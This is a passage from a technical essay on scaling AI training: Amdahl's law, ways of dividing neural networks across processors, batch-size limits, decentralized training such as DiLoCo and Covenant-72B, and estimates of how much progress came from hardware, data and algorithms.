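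If 95 percent of a job that takes one hour on one processor can run in parallel, 16 processors make it 9.1 times faster. With 1,000 processors, the time falls to 0.05 + 0.00095 hours, a speed-up of 19.6. The speed-up cannot exceed 20 however many processors are added, because the 5 percent that cannot be divided always takes three minutes.

The law leaves out the time processors spend communicating, so real machines do worse than it predicts. It also assumes a job of fixed size, which can make it too pessimistic. If the parallel work grows a hundredfold while the undivided part stays at three minutes, 1,000 processors give a speed-up of about 655. Large machines are thus most useful to people with larger problems, and few people had such problems in 2001. Bell and Gray's *What's Next in High-Performance Computing?* says very few applications could use more than 100 processors. At one center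 with about 600, only 1 percent of users ran jobs on more than 256.

### Four ways to divide a neural network

Each training step uses a batch of examples to calculate the gradient, which lists how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. Developers can divide this work among processors in four main ways.

| What they divide | What each processor holds | What the processors exchange |
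|---|---|---|
| The data | A copy of the model and a share of the batch | Gradients for all the parameters, once per step |
| The layers | A few consecutive layers | The output of one group of layers, sent to the next, and gradients sent back |
| The inside of each layer | Part of each layer's tables of parameters | Partial results, within every layer |
| The experts | Some of the model's alternative subnetworks | Pieces of text on their way to the right subnetwork and back |

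Dividing the data is simplest. The loss for a batch is the average loss of its examples, so if N processors have equal shares, the gradient for the whole batch is the average of theirs:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one enormous processor had done all the computation. To average their gradients, the machines can form a ring, and each cuts its gradient into as many pieces as there are machines. Each machine passes a piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes on the sum. The finished pieces then travel around the ring once more so that every machine gets all of them. Each machine sends about twice the gradient's size in data, however many machines there are, but the number of hops grows with the ring.

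A model that is too large for one processor's memory needs another method. If developers divide it by layer, later processors have nothing to do until earlier ones finish. So they cut the batch into smaller pieces and send these through one after another, as on an assembly line. With P stages and M pieces, the simplest schedule leaves each processor idle for this share of the time:

(P − 1) / (M + P − 1)

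Four stages waste 75 percent of their time when the work passes through as a single piece, and 27 percent when it is split into eight pieces. Meta's engineers reduced the waste further by splitting the backward calculation in two and postponing the part that no other stage needs.

Splitting each layer's tables of numbers across processors requires them to exchange data far more often. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) calls this method "chatty" and advises using it only among the GPUs of a single computer.

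The fourth method applies to a mixture of experts, a network with many alternative subnetworks, called experts. The network uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). This saves arithmetic but sends tokens back and forth between processors. Supercomputing System AI Lab's *X-MoE* reports tests on the American supercomputer Frontier, where links inside a computer are about eight times as fast as links between computers. On 64 GPUs, exchanging tokens usually took more than half of the training time for a model with many specialized experts, compared with about 10 percent for a conventional mixture. The CM-2's users had lost much of their machine's power in a similar way.

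Large runs combine these methods. Meta splits individual layers and sets of experts across processors within one zone of a building, assigns different layers to different zones, and divides the data between buildings, so only 11.3 percent of the traffic has to leave a building. Li and colleagues found that this arrangement suits a model that uses all its parameters for every token. In a model with many experts, the gradients become so large that it can be better to assign different layers to different buildings. In tests and simulations, their program for choosing an arrangement made training up to 65 percent faster than Meta's production settings, with no additional chips.

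These arrangements matter more than they would have on Moravec's proposed machine, whose sorting network was meant to deliver a message in the time it takes to run one or two instructions. In Meta's network, 99 percent of messages within a building arrive within 40 microseconds. An H100, a data-center GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022, can do about 40 billion operations in that time.

### Why larger batches stop helping

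Dividing the data among more processors works only while each batch has enough data to divide. Developers can enlarge the batch, but eventually this helps little. The gradient from a few examples is a noisy estimate of the best direction for the whole dataset. Averaging more examples reduces the noise, so each step makes more progress. Once the noise is small, adding examples does little to improve the step.

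OpenAI researchers published a useful approximation of this effect in 2018:

steps needed = S × (1 + C/B)

S is the smallest number of steps that could reach the target loss, B is the batch size and C is the critical batch size. When B equals C, training takes 2S steps. The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, with S as the part that can't be split across processors.

Suppose S is 100,000 steps and C is a million tokens. Training then takes 1.1 million steps with a batch of 100,000 tokens, 200,000 steps with a batch of a million, and 110,000 steps with a batch of 10 million. If developers use ten times as many processors to increase the batch from a million tokens to 10 million, training becomes at most 1.8 times faster and uses 5.5 times as much compute.

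The critical batch size tends to grow during training, as the easy improvements run out and the remaining ones are harder to distinguish from noise, so long runs can use larger batches than short ones. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million. That still makes about 235,000 steps, which have to run one after another. If batch size grows as the 0.3 power of the amount of data, as Epoch AI assumes, ten times the data allows a batch only twice as large and requires five times as many steps.

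### Delivered speed and peak speed

Bell and Gray put early clusters at 5 to 15 percent of their peak speed. For neural networks, the usual measure is model FLOP utilization, the amount of arithmetic that training requires divided by what the chips could have done at full speed in the same time. Training requires about

6 × parameters × tokens

operations. Each parameter takes part in a multiplication and an addition for each token, and the backward calculation needs about twice as many again. For a mixture of experts, only the parameters that a token actually uses count.

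Meta reported a utilization of 38 to 43 percent for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, on 8,000 to 16,000 GPUs. Newer chips and more complicated networks can lower utilization again. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an unusually open project, whose model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) gives the plan as 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months on 11 Nvidia systems, each with 72 GPUs. Each GPU has a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the plan implies a utilization of slightly under 20 percent.

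Most large training runs use a larger share of their hardware's advertised speed than the early clusters did, but still less than half. Part of the improvement comes from the task, since neural networks suit GPUs well. A cluster's advertised FLOP/s is a poor guide to what it can train unless its utilization is also known.

### Where would a single run stop growing?

Delay sets a minimum training time. The steps have to happen in order, and within each step the calculation has to pass through the layers in order and then back again. The total delay is therefore at least

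steps × layers × 2 × delay per layer

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers. If each layer had to wait 40 microseconds in each direction, the waits would add about 19 minutes over 235,000 training steps, which is trivial in a run of weeks. But this minimum delay grows as developers use more steps and deeper networks, and faster arithmetic does not reduce it.

In *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated the limits for a three-month run on the hardware of the time. They concluded that moving data would begin to reduce utilization significantly above about 10²⁸ FLOP, and that a run above about 10³¹ FLOP would be infeasible even at low utilization. These limits depend on the algorithm as well as the hardware. Larger batches, or networks with fewer and wider layers, would raise the limits if they worked well enough. Epoch AI estimates that a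 one-gigawatt data center could train a model with about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the lower limit is only about three times what one such site could do.

Chip failures may become a problem sooner. If a chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 2.4 million has a failure every 13 seconds. In ordinary training, every processor has to finish a step before any can begin the next, so one failure can stop them all. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team simulated such failures in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), using software that removes the broken part of the cluster and continues training with the rest. The cluster spent 88 percent of its time on useful work with 150,000 chips but only 40 percent with 2.4 million, so sixteen times as many chips did about seven times as much work. The team deliberately chose a high failure rate, so these percentages are not a forecast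 for any real cluster.

When the team split the simulated chips into 16 groups that could keep training without one another, useful work at 2.4 million chips rose from 40 to 86 percent. The hardware was the same, but the training algorithm had to tolerate groups whose parameters no longer matched exactly.

### Are the largest machines still commodity clusters?

Like Beowulf, the largest AI data centers are clusters, but their main processors are not commodity parts. Epoch AI defines an AI data center by its specialized hardware, which includes GPUs and custom chips such as Google's TPUs. Nvidia's data-center GPUs descend from video game cards and sell in large numbers, but Nvidia designs them for AI and scientific computing. A Marin-style system links its 72 GPUs with Nvidia's own connections, which an office network could not replace. The wider network relies more on ordinary technology,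 and Meta uses a form of Ethernet there.

As of November 2026, the largest site by power is New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2 in Tennessee is second with 946 megawatts, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks it first by computing capacity. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In May 2026 it was equivalent to 760,000 H100 chips.

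A site can serve users, run experiments and train several models at once, so none of these figures is the size of a training run. The power figures are estimates, which Epoch AI expects to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

The economics have changed more than the basic layout. Beowulf depended on parts developed for other customers, while the AI market is now large enough to pay for its own chips. A university group can still rent these chips, but sales of home and office computers are no longer the main reason prices fall.

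### Training over the ordinary internet

The closest modern version of the original idea is training on computers that different people own and connect through the internet. Bell and Gray expected something like this in 2001, writing that the "Grid", a network of shared computers, would become a Beowulf cluster once programs could tolerate long delays. They pointed to SETI@home, in which volunteers' computers searched radio signals for signs of alien life. It averaged 13 trillion FLOP/s, more than the three fastest supercomputers combined. But each volunteer's computer could analyze a separate piece of the recording without waiting for the others.

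Standard neural network training would be far too slow over home internet connections. Epoch AI takes 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed. At that rate, exchanging the gradients of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days per step, or 5,000 years for all 235,000 steps.

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, gets around this by exchanging results much less often. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023. One round works as follows:

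1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. For site m, the difference is Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The sites average these differences to get Δ.
5. A second optimizer, which is a rule for adjusting parameters, moves θ according to Δ. It also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which is known as momentum.
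6. Every site receives the new θ and begins another round.

Suppose a parameter starts at 10 and two sites change it to 8 and 9. The differences are 2 and 1, which average 1.5, so simply averaging the two models would give 8.5. The second optimizer may move the parameter by more than 1.5 if earlier rounds moved it in the same direction. The DiLoCo paper reports that using this optimizer works much better than simple averaging.

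With H = 500, the sites communicate 500 times less often, and the original experiments showed only a small loss of performance. But the result differs from that of ordinary training, because each site trains for many steps on its own data. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute, based on measurements in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). Eight sites would provide the effective compute of slightly more than five. If the same trend continued to 10,000 sites, training would need six times as much compute as in one place, but nobody has tested anywhere near that many sites.

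Later versions spread the communication out over time. Streaming DiLoCo divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges one fragment at a time while training continues. Decoupled DiLoCo updates the model with results from whichever sites are ready. In Google's tests on models of up to 9 billion parameters, it performed about as well as ordinary training. Google DeepMind (2026) also used it to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. These links were much faster than a home connection, and one company controlled all the machines.

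### The largest internet runs

As of late 2026, Covenant-72B is the largest model known to have been fully pretrained over the ordinary internet. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) let anyone with suitable hardware join and used a blockchain to coordinate and reward participants. A checking program measured whether each contribution reduced the loss and rejected suspicious ones. At least 70 participants joined, and an average of about 17 contributed to each round.

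The sites also compressed the differences between models. From each block of 4,096 numbers, a site sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each site kept a record of what it had left out and added most of it to the next round, so small changes could accumulate until they were large enough to send.

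With 20 sites, each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication. Lidin and colleagues report a "compute utilization" of 94.5 percent, which is the share of time spent computing rather than the share of peak speed reached. A round covered about 236 million tokens, so the 160 GPUs averaged roughly 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or about 22 percent of their peak.

The table compares the largest internet runs with two others. The compute figures for the internet runs come from the rule 6 × parameters × tokens.

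| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute, in FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 internet sites with 8 GPUs each |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Internet sites |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | Up to 20 internet sites with 8 GPUs each |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 GPUs in 5 data centers |
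| Marin | 535 billion, 23 billion per token | 18.75 trillion (planned) | 3 × 10²⁴ (planned) | 792 GPUs in one cluster |
| Grok 4 | Not public | Not public | About 5 × 10²⁶ | A large company cluster |

Covenant-72B used somewhat more compute than GPT-3 did in 2020, and about a thousandth as much as Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Even Marin's plan calls for over five times as much compute as Covenant-72B used. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 2023, but it did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as many tokens, but differences in data quality make this a rough comparison. The result shows that training over slow links need not ruin a model of this size.

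Every Covenant site had to hold the whole model, which took eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the rental cost at about $50 an hour and objects that hardly anyone can afford to join. His company, Macrocosmos, instead divided its model by layer, so each participant needed only one older GPU at about $1.25 an hour. *Agora* (2026) also describes splitting a model, with 8 billion parameters, among internet participants.

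Dividing the layers requires constant communication, but this becomes easier with larger models. If the width of a layer doubles, the data passing between layers doubles while the arithmetic roughly quadruples, so the processors spend relatively less time waiting. Compression also helped Orion-100B, reducing each transfer from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes. Cruz reports a utilization of 30.8 percent during the training phases, about 65 percent of the speed he would expect from the same GPUs in one place. But the company stopped after two days to save money, when the model had seen about a thousandth of the text used for Covenant-72B. Orion-100B therefore tested the connections but gives little evidence of how good a finished model would be. The same caution applies to DiLoCoX, a training system that 0G reports having scaled to 107 billion parameters.

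Epoch AI thinks that finding enough hardware will be harder than coping with slow links. Internet training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest company runs. They would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, but Epoch AI doubts that the trends will continue. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak. A hundred days at that speed would provide about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 40 times what Covenant-72B used but far less than Grok 4 used. Owners of the best chips also have little reason to lend them to a network when they can rent them out or train their own models.

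## How much progress came from processors and how much from algorithms?

A new language model is usually trained with more processors and more text than the last one, and it has a different design, so the result alone doesn't show how much each change contributed. Researchers could test this by retraining old designs at today's scale, but that costs too much. Most have instead fitted an equation to the results of many published models.

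### A scaling law with a date in it

The equation starts from a scaling law, a formula for how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the usual version in 2022:

L = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and dataset, because nobody can predict every next word with certainty. If α is 0.3, each doubling of the parameters shrinks the term A / Nᵅ by 19 percent.

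Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, added the date. They assumed that better methods make every parameter and every token worth more each year:

effective N = N × e^(a × (Y − Y₀))

effective D = D × e^(b × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the year a model came out, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly growth rates of efficiency. The effective values replace N and D in the scaling law. With enough models whose size, data, date and loss are known, a computer can find the values of a and b that fit best. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up, and effective compute doubles every

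ln 2 / (a + b) years

If a is 0.35 and b is 0.69, effective parameters double every two years, effective data doubles every year, and effective compute doubles every eight months. The compute needed to reach a given loss therefore halves every eight months.

### From growth rates to shares

Now suppose that physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute grows twelvefold. Because the two gains multiply, their shares have to come from logarithms:

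log 4 / log 12 = 0.56

Hardware accounts for 56 percent of the growth and algorithms for 44 percent. The split would be the same after five years, even though compute would have grown 1,024-fold and algorithmic efficiency only 243-fold.

These are shares of effective compute. Shares of performance are harder to calculate, because in the scaling law the value of one improvement depends on which others a model already has. Researchers often use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. They make the changes one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each change adds. In the contest between logic solvers, faster hardware added 37 solved problems if it came before the new solvers and 74 if it came after them, an average of 55.5. The new solvers have the same average, so each gets half the credit for the total gain of 111. This rule is fair, but it is a convention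 and can't identify what caused the part of the gain that needed both.

### Images and text up to 2023

In 2020 Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI retrained 15 published image networks and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in about seven years, halving every 16 months. Epoch AI objected that such a result depends on the performance target. An old network can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes algorithms seem to matter less. The same network might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, in which case algorithms seem to account for nearly all the progress. The choice of target can change the estimated pace of algorithmic progress about tenfold. Optimization researchers had the same trouble with problems that their old solvers never finished.

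Epoch AI fitted an equation to about a hundred image networks instead of relying on a single target. It found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Compute and algorithms each accounted for about 45 percent of the progress, and larger datasets for the other 10 percent.

For language, Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 models and had the necessary figures for 231 of them, from 2012 to 2023. They used each model's loss on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval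 of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Extending the trend across 2014 to 2023 implies that better algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so it accounts for 58 percent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Shapley values for pairs of models attribute a larger share of the improvement, between 60 and 95 percent, to scaling, meaning more parameters and more data. Scaling explains 81 percent of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3, and 93 percent of the improvement from a 2018 model to GPT-3.

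The later starting point leaves out the switch to the transformer, a 2017 design in which the network can relate each word directly to all the earlier ones. Nearly all large language models now use it. Ho and colleagues estimated that the switch was equivalent to using 7.2 times the compute, or to nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress, but the interval around the 7.2 estimate ran from 3.3 to 45.7.

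I would trust the halving time more than the figure of 22,000. No pair of models in the data shows a gain that large, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, puts the gain at only about 20-fold for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. But even the halving time is less certain than its popularity suggests, because developers were buying more processors and inventing better methods in the same years, which makes it hard to separate their effects with any equation.

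### Catching up with the best models

A halving time can describe two kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a result that a model has already achieved. Frontier progress is the extra improvement in the best models that comes from better algorithms, for a given growth in compute. Catch-up progress can be much faster, because followers know the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's output.

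A December 2025 analysis measured catch-up directly, using an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores on the index, it fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. For models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year by the median line and almost 60-fold a year by a weighted average of the lines. The individual lines ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, so I don't take either figure very literally.

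One reader objected that the rates came from inefficient reference models. The reader argued that the developers of Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 had made up for weak algorithms with a huge amount of compute, so their models were easy to match with less. The author removed both models and got 16-fold and 44-fold, and the reader withdrew the claim that they drove the result. But the objection does hold in individual cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared about a week after Grok 3 and scored in the same range with, by estimate, roughly a tenth of the compute. Nobody improved the algorithms tenfold in that week, so Anthropic must already have had better ones than xAI.

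Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured such differences between companies. They used 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Their equation splits each score into parts:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + c × log(compute) + period + company + remainder

Here y is the score as a fraction. The period term captures progress that all developers share, the company term captures a developer's lasting advantage, and the remainder is specific to the individual model. Ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent.

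Company effects explained 14 to 18 percent of the differences in performance. Progress shared across companies amounted to a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or between three- and fourfold a year, close to the older estimate for language models. Even within a company, after allowing for date and compute, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

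Mertens and colleagues attributed 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. They compared the best model of their first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of their last, GPT-4.5, which used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. The result depends heavily on GPT-4.5, which they estimated was inefficient for an OpenAI model. OpenAI then trained its successor, GPT-5, with less compute by putting more work into the later stages of training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The share attributed to compute would probably have been lower if the data had run a few months longer.

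Below the frontier, the same data show a larger role for algorithms. The compute needed to score 15 percent, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and 8,000-fold when small developers are included. The findings at and below the frontier can both be true, because a company can use better methods either to match last year's model with less compute or to get more from a much larger run.

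### How much of the algorithm is really data?

Anson Ho, a lead author on the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. The pretraining estimates he found suggest a gain of several-fold a year, but their error bars run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. His own best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the figure was between 2 and 50.

He gave several reasons for the uncertainty. Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, so outsiders have to estimate it, and few models have both a usable estimate and scores on a test that stayed in use for years. He had also assumed in one of his papers that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that dropping this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. None of the estimates fully covers post-training,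 the stages after a model has learned to predict text. These include reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

Ho also doubted his own guess. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the newer model about a million times as efficient, yet their designs are not that different. He thought much of the gain came from better training data. The 2024 study could not separate better data from better algorithms because its equation represents both as the effect of time.

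Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this with their own training runs. They trained published model designs from 2019 to 2025 on public datasets from the same years, in different combinations, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 2019 dataset contained only web pages linked and upvoted by Reddit users. By 2025, public datasets drew on much more of the web, and their makers had trained programs to predict which pages would help a model. At the largest training size, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better designs a 3.7-fold gain. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, and data accounts for two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale.

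These runs were tiny by commercial standards. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, and they think newer designs mattered mainly because they made larger runs possible. But the experiment avoids the main weakness of the fitted equations, because the researchers knew exactly what they had changed and how much compute they had used.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) made a similar division for one well-documented case. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. In 2026 a small open project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 1/600 of the cost. Byrnes suggested that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, code tuned to the machines 2.5 and better data 8. These factors are guesses, and he checked only that they give a plausible total.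 If they are right, learning algorithms, counted separately from code and data, account for a quarter of the saving on a logarithmic scale.

Byrnes also warned against counting the same gain twice. Suppose a company adds processors, its utilization drops from 60 to 40 percent because the network can't keep up, and its engineers bring it back to 60. They may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who counted the new processors at 60 percent utilization has already included that gain under hardware. Byrnes suspected that such double counting partly explains why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that progress was about fourfold a year.

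Distillation causes a similar problem. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher", which takes much less compute than learning from scratch. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Efficiency rose more than thirtyfold if we count only the student's run, but the first student took 103 percent of the teacher's training compute if we count both runs. Later developers still save compute, so distillation belongs in an estimate of catch-up progress. It is much weaker evidence of how little compute someone could have used to train the teacher.

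The table converts the main estimates to yearly gains. Ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals, except for Ho's 80 percent range.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, image recognition | Accuracy of about 100 networks | 2.5-fold (1.4 to 8) |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss of 231 language models | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Test scores, shared progress only | 3- to 4-fold |
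| December 2025 analysis | Least compute for a fixed score | 16- to 60-fold |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | A judgment that includes post-training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| Patel and Han | Small runs with public designs and data | 1.9-fold |

The highest figures come from benchmark scores and include distilled models and models with reasoning training. Developers can also train specifically for the kinds of questions a benchmark contains, so a later model may score higher without being better at much else. Loss on ordinary text is harder to inflate through such training, but it doesn't measure reasoning. The estimates also depend on the test's subject. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their calculation with difficult mathematics problems, shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the spread within companies rose from 41-fold to 186-fold.

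### Cheaper to use is not cheaper to train

The price of using a model has fallen faster than the compute needed to train one, by most estimates. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. On one doctoral-level science test, a score of 75 percent cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Within 18 months, the cost had fallen 750-fold, to 0.04 cents. That is much faster than the average, so a single example is again a poor guide to the overall rate.

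The price of an answer is the price per token times the number of tokens. It depends on the cost of chips, the size of the model, and how much profit competition allows, none of which is training efficiency. In a 2025 study of prices, Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove these influences by looking only at models that anyone can download, where sellers compete to run the same model, and dividing out the falling price of hardware. Prices still fell about threefold a year. Byrnes attributes most of this to distillation, since small models improve whenever the models they are trained to imitate do.

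Training compute and the price of use can move in opposite directions. A developer who expects many users may train a small model on far more text than is efficient for training alone, because each later answer then costs less. Patel and Han say that leading models get up to 100 times as much training data as the optimal amount for their size under the scaling law. Such training looks like great progress if measured only by price, but wasteful if measured only by training compute.

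### OpenAI's loss record

Until late 2026, outsiders knew little about how loss had changed in the leading companies' models. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published the record for the company's models, hoping that developers would agree on shared safety limits based on it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that progress in AI mostly comes from training better predictors of data, so developers should track how well their models predict.

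The measure is log-perplexity, the average loss per token. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A loss of 0.99 is like choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens each time, and a loss of 0.76 is like choosing among 2.1.

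METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, a scaling law predicts that the decline should instead slow, because each further drop in loss should take a larger multiple of effective compute than the last.

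Effective compute therefore grew much faster, unless the measurement is wrong, but the published data can't show whether processors or algorithms were responsible. The scaling law that includes a date requires each model's parameter count and number of training tokens, and OpenAI published only dates and losses. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that, a larger training run, a better design and a training mix with more code would all look alike.

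Even the size of the gain is uncertain, because nobody knows E, the lowest possible loss on this code. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this unknown floor among the weaknesses that Pachocki himself named. If, for illustration, the loss above the floor is proportional to effective compute raised to the power −0.15, then going from a loss of 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 21 times the effective compute with a floor of 0.5, and about 4,000 times with a floor of 0.7.

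The bend in the line may also be partly an artifact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. With longer tokens, a model makes fewer predictions, but each is harder, so the average loss per token rises. That would hide some progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspected an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, although OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small.

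In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that when it fixed the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of research at once, on a stock of processors that had kept growing. This fits well with Mowshowitz's observation that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If gw is right, the steep part of the line mostly reflects a backlog being cleared, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake. I think this is the most likely explanation for much of the bend, but it doesn't exclude others, including help from AI systems in the research. It also doesn't separate the contribution of processors from that of ideas, because the backlog contained both.

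Models still improved during the flat years. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's later reasoning model, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so doesn't affect this loss. Reinforcement learning is a change of method, but it also uses a great deal of compute, so the gain didn't come entirely from algorithms.

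Anthropic responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which shows that the loss of the company's models has also fallen over time. The same day, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, supplied some of the information missing from both charts. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Grok 4 had used about five times that much in 2025. Grok models may be inefficient and therefore a poor comparison, and the 10²⁶ limit applies to single training runs and excludes the experiments and teacher models behind them. Still, this is the best evidence so far that a company can advance the frontier without the largest training runs, and it is hard to reconcile with crediting scale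 for 80 to 90 percent of progress in 2026.

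## Do better algorithms pay off only on large machines?

Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. A laboratory could test this directly by training one model with the old algorithms and another with the new ones, then comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study led by MIT researchers, reports an attempt to do this. Gundlach and colleagues found only a small part of the gain on small models, and concluded that most of the rest appears only in large training runs.

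### Taking a modern transformer apart

The MIT team began with a 3.6-million-parameter transformer and replaced its newer components with older ones, one at a time. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, which all of them could achieve.

Most of the components mattered little. A newer activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's total into its output, saved a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of marking each word's position saved a factor of 1.44. Different schedules for shrinking the training steps changed the result by less than 5 percent. The two largest gains came from Adam and normalization. Adam, a rule for adjusting parameters, beat plain gradient descent by a factor of 1.67. Normalization keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, and applying it before each layer instead of after saved a factor of 1.87.

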